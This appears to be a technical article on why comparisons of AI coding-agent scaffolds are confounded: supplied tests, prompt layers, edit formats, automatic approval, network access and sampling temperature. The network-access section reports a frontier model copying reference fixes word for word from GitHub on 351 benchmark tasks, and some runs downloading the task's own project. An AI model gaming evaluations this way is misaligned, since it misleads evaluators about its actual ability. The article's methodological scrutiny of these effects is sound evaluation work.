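The supplied tests must have included security checks. Without tests, o3 wrote working code, secure or not, on 89.0% of tasks, so fixing broken code could explain at most 11.0 points of its 27.5-point gain after one retry. At least 16.5 points came from tasks where the code already worked but was insecure, and functional tests alone would not have triggered a retry on those tasks.

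Tests can also hide differences between models. o3 led Gemini 2.5 Flash by 13.0 points before any retries, but by only 2.9 after up to three. When nearly every agent can reach the top of the scale, the benchmark is a poor measure of which one writes better code unaided.

Zou and colleagues found similar gains in all three scaffolds. After one round of error logs from the grading tests, Codex rose from 38.0% to 82.0%, Claude Code from 38.6% to 84.0% and OpenHands from 33.9% to 75.9%. The logs could show the faulty line and the value the test expected, which is far more information than a file name provides. As in the Aider experiment, the feedback came from the grading tests, so these gains are also closer to an upper bound.

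Agents may not benefit equally from having the same tests in the same folder. Codex and OpenHands can find and run the tests on their own, while Aider depends on the script that runs it to approve the command or pass back the results. An evaluator has to decide whether every agent gets test results or none does, and check that the scaffolds implement that choice.

A project's Git history can contain the answer. Benchmarks built from real issues rewind the project to the point before the fix, but later commits may still be stored in the folder, where an agent with a shell can read them. Bhola and colleagues deleted the fix and everything after it, then checked that none of it remained. They cancelled 12 runs because the check failed. They later found five more runs in which an agent had looked up an older commit that changed one of the relevant files. Those commits were a legitimate part of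 the project's past, so deleting them would have changed the task. Bhola and colleagues excluded the five runs instead, which changed none of the main results by more than one point.

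## Instructions and edit formats

Evaluators who want a fair comparison usually give every agent the same prompt as well as the same files. In practice that means the same task text, which is only part of what the model reads. Its instructions come in five layers:

- the task statement, such as a GitHub issue
- the evaluator's additions, such as MT-Sec's rule about keeping to the given files
- the scaffold's system prompt, which describes the agent's role and how it should work
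- the tool descriptions, which list what the model can call and with what inputs
- the edit-format rules, which explain how to write a change so that the scaffold can apply it

A "uniform prompt" normally covers only the task statement and the evaluator's additions. The other three layers come with the scaffold and vary widely. Barbaste and colleagues found that mini-swe-agent's system prompt opens by describing the model as a helpful assistant that can interact with a computer, and adds little else about its character. OpenHands builds its prompt from 18 named sections, including ones on security and version control. Aider has a separate prompt, with its own examples, for each of its 13 edit formats.

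The layers also overlap. Pi, a small open-source scaffold, builds its system prompt from the tools that are switched on, so disabling a tool also changes the prompt. In MT-Sec, the BaxBench task statements contained format rules for a model with no scaffold, which had to put its code between special markers. MT-Sec kept these rules in the agents' prompts and added a note telling the agents to ignore them.

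Models run in the same scaffold may still get different prompts. OpenCode chooses among nine base prompts by looking for words such as "claude" or "gpt" in the model's name. Its default prompt requires answers of fewer than four lines, but its Claude prompt has no such limit. Codex's prompt for GPT-5.2 has explicit rules against committing code that are missing from its prompt for GPT-5.5. Comparing those two models in Codex therefore also means comparing two sets of instructions.

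### Native, shared and tuned system prompts

The simplest policy is to give every agent the same task text and leave its system prompt unchanged. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) follows this policy, running most Claude and GPT models in Claude Code and Codex, and the remaining models in mini-swe-agent. It attributes each score to a combination of model, scaffold and effort setting. MT-Sec mostly follows the same policy, but OpenHands needed an extra prompt to keep it going for three turns.

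The best argument for testing agents with their native prompts is that the prompts are part of the product, and people use Codex with its own prompt. But a few sentences of good advice can be mistaken for a better scaffold. If only one agent's prompt includes an instruction to test the work before finishing, that agent may score higher because of an instruction anyone could copy into the other prompt.

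An evaluator can remove most of that difference by writing one system prompt for all the scaffolds and changing only a short section on tools. Vats and Golev (2026) did this with three scaffolds in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. A shared prompt makes the most sense for studying how a scaffold works, such as how it manages context or recovers from errors. This approach would be harder with Aider, because so much of its prompt explains the edit format.

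The last option is to tune a prompt for each agent, ideally on tasks that don't appear in the final test. This gives every agent a chance to do its best on the benchmark, which matters if its makers wrote the native prompt for interactive use and the benchmark runs without a user. It also takes the most work of all the options.

There is some evidence that tuning the system prompt alone achieves little. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a system that automatically improves a scaffold that starts with only a shell. The improved scaffold resolved 71.9% of SWE-bench Verified. According to Barbaste and colleagues, the gains came from changes to the tools, the long-term memory and the middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools), and changing the system prompt alone did not produce them. This result comes from one system, and it doesn't rule out harm from a badly chosen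 shared prompt.

Native prompts seem the best default for comparing finished scaffolds. An evaluator could rerun a sample of tasks with a shared prompt to check whether the ranking depends on the prompts. No one appears to have published such a test for Aider, Codex and OpenHands.

### A small test on τ-bench

The closest available experiment comes from customer service. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer and updates a shop's database. The benchmark ships with four scaffolds that differ mainly in how they instruct the model and how it must write its actions:

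- "Tool-calling" uses structured calls.
- "Few-shot" adds example conversations.
- "Act" has the model write each action as text.
- "React" has it write out its reasoning before each action.

They also treat mistakes differently. A badly formed call ends the whole attempt in tool-calling, whereas react tolerates it.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models in all four scaffolds on the same 15 retail tasks, with one trial per cell. These are the average rewards, where 1 means the agent completed every task:

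| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| React | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o ties with Sonnet in act but comes last in react. Its range of 0.267 amounts to only four tasks out of 15. When the researchers reran Sonnet in tool-calling with identical settings, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a change of two tasks. None of the differences between a model's best and worst scaffolds was statistically significant. The most consistent result is that react came last for all three models, but this justifies little more than running a bigger test.

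### Rewording the task

The evidence about the task statement itself is better. For *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) rewrote 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro to resemble what developers type. Real requests are usually short and casual, and 88% contain little beyond the problem itself, compared with 7% of the benchmark task statements. Seven models attempted both versions in mini-swe-agent, three times each.

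The realistic requests lowered the resolve rate by 6.4 points on average and changed the ranking. MiMo V2.5 Pro, an open-weight model from Xiaomi, moved from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. But the margins were small. Qwen3.7 Plus led MiMo by 1.0 point on the original text and trailed it by 0.5 points on the realistic version.

Kim and colleagues then tested the style and content of requests separately on four of the models. Rewriting a task in a casual style while keeping all the information had no significant effect on any of them. Removing the reproduction steps and the details of the user's environment from bug reports also made little difference, but removing the description of what the software should do lowered scores by 7.1 to 8.9 points. For feature requests, removing the reason for wanting the feature lowered scores by 3.4 points on average,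 though most of that drop came from one model.

So an evaluator who adapts task text for different scaffolds can probably reword it safely but shouldn't drop a sentence about the expected behaviour. These results come from one minimal scaffold and leave out the strongest models of the time. A scaffold that asked clarifying questions or searched more widely might lose less performance.

*SWE-sweep* (2026) contains a more extreme example. Its agents normally have to find and fix bugs without a bug report, and OpenAI's Sol 5.6 model, running in mini-swe-agent, fixed only 2.9% of them. The model fixed 75.3% when the prompt included information from the original GitHub issues, but only 19.2% when the prompt gave the exact line ranges to change without the issue text.

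### Moving the same instruction

Even identical wording can have different effects depending on where it appears. Rawal and colleagues wrote a short security policy for each MT-Sec task, describing a possible weakness and how to avoid it. They put the policy in different parts of the conversation and ran four models without a scaffold. These are the correct-and-secure rates on expansion tasks, in percent:

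| Model | No policy | System prompt | First turn | Final turn | Every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 30.6 | 32.4 | 33.9 | 35.5 | 32.3 |
| o3 | 31.0 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 34.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4o | 26.7 | 28.9 | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.0 | 24.1 | 28.9 | 25.5 | 28.5 |

For o4-mini, the best and worst placements differ by 3.2 points, almost as much as the 3.3 points between Codex and Aider when both used GPT-5 on the same tasks. Some of the difference between placements could be chance, but it is large enough to make placement worth controlling.

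For the three OpenAI models, repeating the policy at every turn produced worse results than stating it once at the end. In one case, o4-mini had written a correct list of secure hashing algorithms. After the policy was repeated, it rewrote that part to load algorithms by name and included a name that Python's hashing library doesn't recognise, so the program crashed and failed its tests.

DeepSeek-V3 shows the opposite pattern. It did best with the policy in the first turn and fell below its no-policy score with the policy in the system prompt or the final turn, so no placement is neutral for every model.

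An evaluator can at least put instructions in the same place for every agent. This is easy to get wrong because scaffolds offer different places for them. For example, if an evaluator puts a rule in a project instruction file for Codex and in the chat message for Aider, the same text appears at different positions in the context.

### Search-and-replace, diffs and whole files

A model also has to write its changes in a form that the scaffold can apply. Aider has three main formats for this. In search-and-replace, the model copies the lines it is replacing and then writes the new ones. In a unified diff, which is similar to what Git displays, it puts a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one. In the whole-file format, it writes out the entire file again, which uses more tokens but doesn't require it to identify the old text exactly.

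Rawal and colleagues tried all three formats on the SecCodePLT tasks. The table gives correct-and-secure rates in percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran without reasoning:

| Model and format in Aider | Single turn | Expansion | Editing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, search-and-replace | 50.4 | 7.0 | 19.7 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, unified diff | 50.7 | 29.3 | 41.8 | 44.2 |
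| Gemini 2.5 Flash, whole file | 53.9 | 31.7 | 41.5 | 47.9 |
| o4-mini, search-and-replace | 68.8 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 56.2 |
| o4-mini, unified diff | 69.6 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 57.5 |
| o4-mini, whole file | 67.3 | 32.4 | 42.9 | 54.4 |
| o3, search-and-replace | 67.2 | 37.8 | 42.0 | 53.2 |
| o3, unified diff | 69.1 | 38.2 | 42.9 | 55.9 |
| o3, whole file | 68.1 | 38.7 | 45.4 | 52.6 |

On the expansion tasks, o3's scores varied by no more than one percentage point across the formats, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's ranged from 7.0% to 31.7%. Aider's default format for Flash was search-and-replace. An evaluator who accepted the defaults would have reported that o4-mini beat Flash by 26 points, but the gap is 0.7 points when both models use whole files.

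Flash did so badly because the search text has to match the file exactly, including spaces, indentation and comments. If the model copies a line but leaves out the comment at the end, Aider finds no match, leaves that part of the file unchanged and reports the error to the model. If the match still fails after the usual three retries, the user's next request starts from code that lacks the change. Rawal and colleagues report that Flash often reached the retry limit.

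The single-turn scores hardly changed because each task began with an empty file, so there was little existing text to match. Refactoring scores also held up, probably because the first turn already asks for the complete function, which may still pass the tests if later edits fail. In expansion, the function that the tests check usually isn't added until the final turn, so there is nothing to test if that edit fails.

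The format doesn't explain all of Flash's trouble in Aider. Its 41.9% without a scaffold is still 10.2 points above its whole-file result.

Models can also struggle with diffs when they run without a scaffold. In another MT-Sec experiment, six models wrote a full program in the first turn and then only diffs. All six did worse on editing tasks than when they rewrote the program each time. The loss was 2.2 points for o3, but o4-mini fell from 48.1% to 37.7% and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 42.9% to 22.6%. All six also produced more code that worked but was insecure.

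GPT-5 did better alone, where it wrote complete programs, than in any of the three scaffolds, where it could make partial edits. The edit format is unlikely to be the main reason, at least in Aider, because o4-mini scored lower on editing tasks in Aider than alone (42.9% compared with 48.1%) even when it wrote whole files.

### What happens when an edit doesn't match

Most scaffolds now use some form of exact text replacement. Rombaut attributes this to developers finding it more reliable than asking models for line numbers. But two scaffolds that nominally use the same format can treat the same mistake differently.

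The scaffold in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) makes up to nine attempts to place an edit. It starts with an exact match, then ignores differences in spacing and indentation, and later looks for a block with the right first and last lines. A model that often drops a space would do well in this scaffold and badly in one that requires an exact match. However, a loose match can change the wrong code.

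Search text can also match in more than one place. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested whether each edit format could reproduce 97 edits known to be correct. Search-and-replace failed on 11, always because the search text appeared more than once. Applying edits in Aider's style changes the first match, which may be the wrong one, without warning the model. OpenHands returns an error instead, so the model can add more surrounding text.

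A poor format may raise costs more than it lowers scores. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) gave agents a tool that edits code by its structure, for example by replacing a function. Without the tool, the agents had to edit by text replacement. GPT-5-mini's accuracy then fell by only 1.4 points, but its cost rose by 38.7% because it needed more attempts and checking. A comparison of resolve rates alone would have missed most of this effect.

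### Training models for a format

A model's training affects which formats it can use well. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on different formats and averaged each copy's results over five sets of editing tasks. The copy that rewrote all the code solved 57.1%. Copies trained on diffs with line numbers solved between 14.1% and 37.7%, although some could see numbered source code. Replacing the line numbers with a few lines of surrounding code raised the score to 54.4%, and having the model rewrite whole functions raised it to 57.3%.

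These models are older and much smaller than those in today's leading agents, so the size of the gaps may not carry over. Line numbers still cause difficulty, though. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a current model whose edits give a line number followed by at least one line to delete. In preliminary experiments, requiring the deleted line made off-by-one errors in the model's line numbers less likely.

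A model trained on one edit format may be at a disadvantage in a scaffold that requires another. Some scaffolds, including Aider and OpenCode, therefore change the format to suit the model. OpenCode switches between text replacement and a patch format. Using one format for every model would make the inputs equal but could recreate Flash's problem.

For a comparison of scaffolds, it makes more sense to keep each scaffold's own edit format and count the edits that fail to apply. For a comparison of models inside Aider, an evaluator could try all three formats on a separate set of tasks and use the best one for each model. The extra runs are worth doing to avoid reporting a 26-point gap that mostly reflects the format.

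### Turning off linting

Aider's error check after each edit uses a linter, a program that examines code without running it. Rawal and colleagues switched this off for four models on the SecCodePLT tasks. The correct-and-secure rate changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Model in Aider | Single turn | Expansion | Editing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | −4.2 | −1.4 | −0.1 | −2.7 |
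| o3 | +1.5 | −0.9 | +3.5 | +4.7 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | −2.7 | −1.0 | −4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −2.2 | −1.2 | +1.0 | −0.8 |

Rawal and colleagues conclude that linting is slightly more useful over several turns. The expansion column supports this, since all four models did worse without linting, but the other columns are mixed and most of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. The models differ most clearly on refactoring, where o3 gained 4.7 points without linting and GPT-4o lost 4.3. This may be because each problem the linter reports prompts another rewrite, which can fix a weaker model's mistakes but can also lead a stronger model to break working code.

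## Automatic approval, scripted users and network access

Approving agents' actions by hand would take far too long in a large benchmark. MT-Sec's 792 single-turn tasks and 2,376 three-turn conversations come to 7,920 user messages for each scaffold, or 23,760 for all three. If each message led to two approval questions that took ten seconds each, someone would spend about 130 hours answering them.

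Having a person approve actions would also make the comparison less even. Declining a bad command gives the agent a hint, and nobody could give such hints equally across three scaffolds and thousands of runs. Rawal and colleagues therefore used auto-confirmation, in which a program approves the agent's actions. But their settings gave the three scaffolds different permissions.

### How each scaffold runs alone

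**Codex** has two separate controls. The sandbox limits what its commands can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex stops to ask for more access. Rawal and colleagues set the sandbox to "workspace-write", which lets Codex edit files and run commands in the project folder, and approvals to "never", which means Codex never asks. According to OpenAI's current documentation, this sandbox blocks network access by default, and turning off the approval prompts doesn't lift its limits, so commands that need the network will fail.

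**OpenHands** ran in headless mode, which has no interactive screen. According to OpenHands' *Headless mode*, this mode approves every action, and the user can't change that. It also can't use a model to judge which actions are risky. To create a conversation, Rawal and colleagues sent the first of three messages at the start and wrote a function that played the user and sent the other two.

**Aider** ran under a script that accepted every suggestion and executed the commands. Aider's own option for unattended use, `--yes-always`, is more cautious. It approves new files but declines shell commands, according to OpenOxide's *Approval Flow*, a guide based on the source code of several scaffolds. Declining them was a deliberate choice. In April 2025, a contributor proposed that Aider stop and ask about shell commands even with the option on. Gauthier rejected the idea in the discussion of DhivakarK-git's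 *Make confirm_ask behavior consistent with explicit confirmation handling*, because people who use the option often intend to leave Aider unsupervised.

If all three agents try to install a Python package, Codex can't download it under its default network setting. OpenHands and the scripted Aider both run the installer, but Aider with its own unattended option would skip the command. A smaller difference is that Aider commits its edits automatically, whereas Codex can't commit without further permission because its sandbox makes the project's Git records read-only.

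An evaluator repeating the comparison today would probably run Codex through `codex exec`, its command for scripts. According to OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode*, this command starts in a read-only sandbox, so the agent can't edit anything if the evaluator forgets to select workspace-write. The older `--full-auto` flag still works but prints a warning. For a conversation, `codex exec resume` sends the next message to an existing session. Another option makes Codex ignore the settings file on the evaluator's computer, which could otherwise change the results unnoticed.

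Codex's reviewing agent, which can grant or refuse requests, could also stand in for the person. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's use of this set-up for its own work. The agent requires interactive approvals, so it doesn't run when approvals are set to "never". In a benchmark, it would be closer to supervised use than a blanket rule is, but it would add another model's judgement and extra costs to one of the scaffolds.

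### Why a blanket yes changes Aider most

Aider relies on a person far more than Codex does. Its developers describe it as pair programming and provide notifications for when it is waiting for input. OpenOxide lists eight questions that Aider may ask. Some are about permission to act, such as running a command or creating a file. Others are about what to add to the chat for the model to see next, such as a file, a web page or a command's output.

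Suppose a model's reply mentions `config.py`, includes the address of an example website and suggests installing a package. A developer might add the file, ignore the address and decline the installation because the package is already installed. A script that accepts everything would add the file, try to load the website and run the installer, so the model would write its next reply from a different context than the developer would have given it. In Codex, the model would decide whether to open the file, regardless of the approval setting.

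In MT-Sec, Aider sometimes tried to load a made-up web address from a comment or example in the code, although Rawal and colleagues had turned web scraping off. A person would have recognised the address as an example. The attempt produced only a browser error.

The other scaffolds also depend on people to some extent. Rawal and colleagues found that when Codex met ambiguous instructions, it often reasoned repeatedly about what the user wanted, and sometimes continued without being sure. They attribute this to Codex having started as a tool to assist developers rather than replace them. A real user could have clarified the instructions in one sentence, but MT-Sec's scripted user could only send the next request.

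### Deadlocks and conversations that ended early

Automatic approval sometimes led to deadlocks and timeouts in all three scaffolds, when an agent tried to install a package that the test environment didn't support or call a tool that wasn't there. In Aider, some models also imported packages that don't exist.

It is normal for Aider to suggest installing packages. NewReleases' *paul-gauthier/aider v0.52.0* lists this among the shell commands that Aider began to offer in that version, along with running the program and trying new tests. A developer who saw the installer hang would cancel it and tell the model to use something else, but the script had already approved the command.

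Rawal and colleagues responded by filtering out requests that needed pre-installed dependencies and rerunning the affected cases. They don't report how many cases were affected in each scaffold. It is also unclear whether "requests" means whole tasks or only the agents' attempts to install things. If whole tasks were removed, the scores would cover a different set of tasks, and the comparison would be fair only if every agent lost the same ones.

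OpenHands had a different problem in MT-Sec. It tended to end conversations early, and when it did, it never received the remaining turns. This would hardly matter in ordinary use, since the user could return with another request.

To prevent this, Rawal and colleagues told OpenHands in advance that the work had three steps. In the prompt, they instructed it to complete one step at a time, save the file and ask for the next. They also told it not to ask for clarification and to make reasonable assumptions if details were missing. A few runs still stopped early, and the researchers reran those until they had code from all three turns.

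The extra prompt may have affected the code as well as the length of the conversation. An agent told that two more requests are coming might make its first version easier to extend. The ban on questions could also have spared OpenHands some of the uncertainty that slowed Codex down. But long instructions about procedure might distract the model from the task. Nobody has measured these effects, so it isn't clear whether the prompt helped or hurt OpenHands.

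### Why selective reruns can favour one agent

Rerunning a failed attempt can change a comparison even if the failure had nothing to do with the agent's ability to write code. In an invented example, an agent solves 40% of tasks when its runs reach the end, but 10% of its runs break off early. The agent scores 0.9 × 40% = 36% if the evaluator counts those runs as failures, and 40% if the evaluator reruns them until they finish. An agent whose runs never break off gets the same score either way, so the choice of rule changes the gap between the two agents by 4 percentage points.

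The scaffolds' multi-turn averages in MT-Sec were only 2.0 points apart. OpenHands averaged 34.2% after the reruns. If 6% of its conversations had ended early and counted as failures, its average would have dropped by about 2 points. The drop could have been smaller, because code from the first turn of a refactoring task can already pass the tests.

This calculation assumes that a rerun is as likely to succeed as any other run. That may be wrong if early stopping is related to the quality of the attempt. If OpenHands tended to stop when it had misunderstood the task, keeping only the complete conversations would remove some of its worst attempts. If it tended to stop because its first version was already good, the reruns could have replaced successes with failures.

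Whether a rerun is fair depends on the cause of the failure. An outage at the model's provider is unrelated to the scaffold, so a rerun is reasonable. But OpenHands itself ended the conversation after one turn, although the artificial set-up made this a bigger problem than it would be for a developer. Continuing the same conversation would have been better than starting again, because it would have kept the agent's first attempt and matched what a user would do. Rawal and colleagues note that OpenHands can resume a conversation by reloading its memory, but they chose an uninterrupted run to keep the procedure consistent.

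*SWE-Bench Pro V2* has a clearer rule for repeating attempts in its test of three models in three scaffolds. If the time limit or an infrastructure problem ended an attempt and its code had not passed, the researchers reran it once and counted the second result. They applied this rule to all nine combinations of model and scaffold.

Even this rule can help some agents more than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one agent fails through a timeout on 10% of tasks and another on 1%, and that 30% of reruns succeed. The first agent gains 3 points and the second gains 0.3. The slower agent benefits because it gets more second chances, and attempts that succeed despite reaching the time limit are never rerun.

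The same study also counted some environment problems as failures. Pi and OpenCode used a different copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, than the grader did. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with its own copy and the grader then crashed. None of these attempts used mini-swe-agent, the third scaffold. One could argue for rerunning the 13 attempts with matching software, or for keeping them as failures because the scaffold had changed the environment.

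An evaluator can deal with most of this by setting the rule for reruns before testing and publishing two scores for each agent, one from first attempts only and one after reruns. If both sets of scores rank the agents in the same order, the reruns don't matter much. If the order changes, readers need to know how many runs of each agent the evaluator repeated and why.

### Switching off shell commands in Aider

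Rawal and colleagues tested one part of auto-confirmation directly. They ran four models in Aider on the SecCodePLT tasks with the script no longer approving and running shell commands. The correct-and-secure rate changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Model in Aider | Single turn | Expansion | Editing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | −5.2 | −2.4 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| o3 | +2.1 | −1.1 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
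| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −1.2 | −3.1 | +1.6 | +7.0 |

Eight of the 16 results went up and eight went down, with an average change of +0.2 points, so there is no sign that running commands helped or hurt in general. Each test had 400 tasks, and most of the changes amount to fewer than ten tasks and could be due to chance.

The two largest changes might be real. Without shell commands, o4-mini lost 5.2 points in single turn, or about 21 tasks, and did at least slightly worse on every type of conversation. DeepSeek-V3 gained 7.0 points on refactoring without them, or about 28 tasks. Its refactoring score had shown an unusual drop, from 49.0% alone to 23.7% in Aider. Turning off linting or adding the repository map made that score slightly worse, so of the three features, only the shell commands could account for part of the drop, and most of it remains unexplained.

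This test also comes closest to Aider's own unattended option, which declines shell commands. If Rawal and colleagues had used that option for the main comparison, Aider's score would probably have risen or fallen by a few points at most, though GPT-5 wasn't among the four models. A few points would be enough to move Aider from first to last among the three scaffolds, or from last to first.

Rawal and colleagues conclude that some of Aider's features may need human oversight rather than automatic approval. DeepSeek-V3's refactoring result fits that view, but o4-mini's results don't. The experiment compared accepting every command with accepting none, whereas a developer would accept only the useful ones. Commands were also of little use in MT-Sec's tasks, so switching off the shell would probably do more harm in a real project with a test suite.

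### Network access is a permission too

An agent with an open network connection can read documentation and download packages, as a developer would. If the benchmark uses real issues from public projects, the agent can also find the published fix. Two agents with the same files and prompt are therefore not on equal terms if only one can reach GitHub.

During the repairs that led to *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the researchers found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points of its score on the benchmark, which had 731 tasks at that point. Copying a solution therefore doesn't prove that the model was unable to write one, and marking every run that contacted GitHub as a failure would have made the model look much weaker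 than it was.

Network access may matter less for a stronger model. With the network open, 32 of 642 Claude Opus 5 runs (5.0%) contacted sites that host code, and 25 of those runs downloaded the project the task came from. But Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the same tasks with the network closed, so access could hardly have improved its score. The effect of access on a comparison depends on how often an agent looks for the fix and how often it can't solve the task without it.

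*SWE-Bench Pro V2* also cites *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair of the original benchmark, in which stricter controls turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. Those controls hid test material and blocked code-hosting sites, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from network access.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* changes the network rule during the run. The network is open during environment setup and closes when the agent starts work, except for the connection to the model. It opens again for grading because 32 of the tasks download software during their tests. Allowing a single address is safer than blocking a list of known sites, since the list will always miss some. The researchers also grade each patch in a fresh container, so only the submitted changes to the project affect the result.

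Closing the network for commands doesn't block web tools that run elsewhere. Codex's web search is separate from its sandbox and by default returns pages from an index that OpenAI maintains, even when commands have no network access. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* turned off web search in Codex and the web tools in Claude Code. In MT-Sec, Rawal and colleagues disabled web browsing in OpenHands and stopped Aider from installing or updating its browser, but they don't describe a common network rule for shell commands. MT-Sec's tasks don't come from GitHub issues, so there was no published fix to look up, but access to packages could still have differed between the scaffolds.

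The simplest way to equalise these permissions is to put every agent in the same kind of container, with the same packages and network rule, and let it do anything inside. OpenAI's documentation supports turning off Codex's own sandbox if the container provides the isolation. Turning off the sandbox also switches web search from the stored index to live pages unless the evaluator disables it.

A closed network makes the test less like ordinary work. OpenAI lets its own Codex agents reach expected sites and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. An evaluator who wants to compare finished products could similarly limit every agent's network access to the same package server. If there is no network, the agents should at least be told. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* added facts about the environment to five task statements, such as the lack of a network connection or the exact version of a package, so that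 an agent wouldn't fail because of a reasonable but wrong assumption.

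## Temperature and chance differences between runs

Even when two agents get the same files, task text and permissions, each agent's score can change from run to run. A model normally picks each token partly at random, so the same agent can fix a bug in one run and miss it in the next. Evaluators often set the temperature to 0 to prevent this, but coding agents' scores vary about as much at 0 as at other settings, and some models do much worse at 0.

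### What temperature changes

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score, z. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i and T is the temperature. The sum covers all the tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. A small T widens the gaps between the scores, which makes the top-scoring token more likely.

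Suppose a model is about to write a command and has three options, with invented scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Next token | Score | T = 0 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `grep` | 2 | 100% | 77.1% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| `find` | 1 | 0% | 18.5% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| `ls` | 0 | 0% | 4.4% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

The formula can't divide by 0, so software treats T = 0 as an instruction to take the top token every time.

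Even a small chance of picking a token other than the top one adds up over a long run. A model that picked its top token 99.9% of the time would do so 1,000 times in a row in only 37% of runs. Setting T to 0 should remove this source of variation. It also prevents one scaffold from running the model at 0 while another runs it at 1.

Some reasoning models don't let users change the temperature. Rawal and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's o1 at its default, for example. A likely reason is that developers train reasoning models by sampling many varied attempts, so always taking the top token would make a model run under different conditions from its training.

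### Why runs still differ at 0

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from an AI company, traces most of the remaining variation to the way servers group requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums. Servers process several users' requests together, and fast code adds the numbers in an order that depends on the number of requests. The server's load can therefore change the scores slightly, and if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first.

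In the article's test of this, a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when asked the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". With code that always added numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. That code took 42 seconds on a test that normally took 26, and evaluators can't install it on a company's hosted model.

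A coding agent has other sources of variation. A test command might print "12 passed in 0.41s" in one run and "0.43s" in the next, which gives the model slightly different context. A slow server can push an agent past a time limit. The provider can update a hosted model without changing its name, so alternating between agents is safer than testing one this week and another the next.

Even the grading of a finished submission can vary. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make programs run faster, ten of 173 submissions switched between correct and incorrect when the same checks ran again. Seven had numerical errors close to the permitted limit, and the other three failed to run on one attempt.

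### How much coding agents vary

The largest measurement comes from Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran three open-weight models in two scaffolds on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, at each model's recommended temperature and at 0. They repeated every combination ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. The table shows the average resolve rate, with the standard deviation between the ten repeats in parentheses:

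| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
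| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The standard deviation was no smaller at temperature 0 in any of the six rows. In each of the twelve settings, the best and worst of the ten repeats differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A 2-point improvement based on one run of each agent may therefore be due to chance.

Setting the temperature to 0 mostly delays the point where two runs diverge. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the first difference typically came at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature 0, both very early in a run.

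One early difference between runs can decide whether a model solves a task. Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, had to add a feature to Django's Paginator class. Its output was identical in two runs for the first 93 tokens. Then it wrote in the first run that it would search for the class, and in the second run that it would check the source code. In the first run, it searched a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

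Short tasks leave less room for small differences to grow. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 150 tasks that each required only the right function calls. Over ten repeats at temperature 0, between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks changed outcome at least once. *WatchPoint* (2026) tests agents on web development. Between only two runs at temperature 0, 11.5% of its tasks changed outcome for one model and 12.7% for another. The studies used different models, but the contrast fits the idea that these differences grow over a long run.

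The overall pass rate can stay the same even when the outcomes of individual tasks change. *ComponentBench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of the tasks in each of its two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks passed in one run and failed in the other.

### Whether 0 is fair to every model

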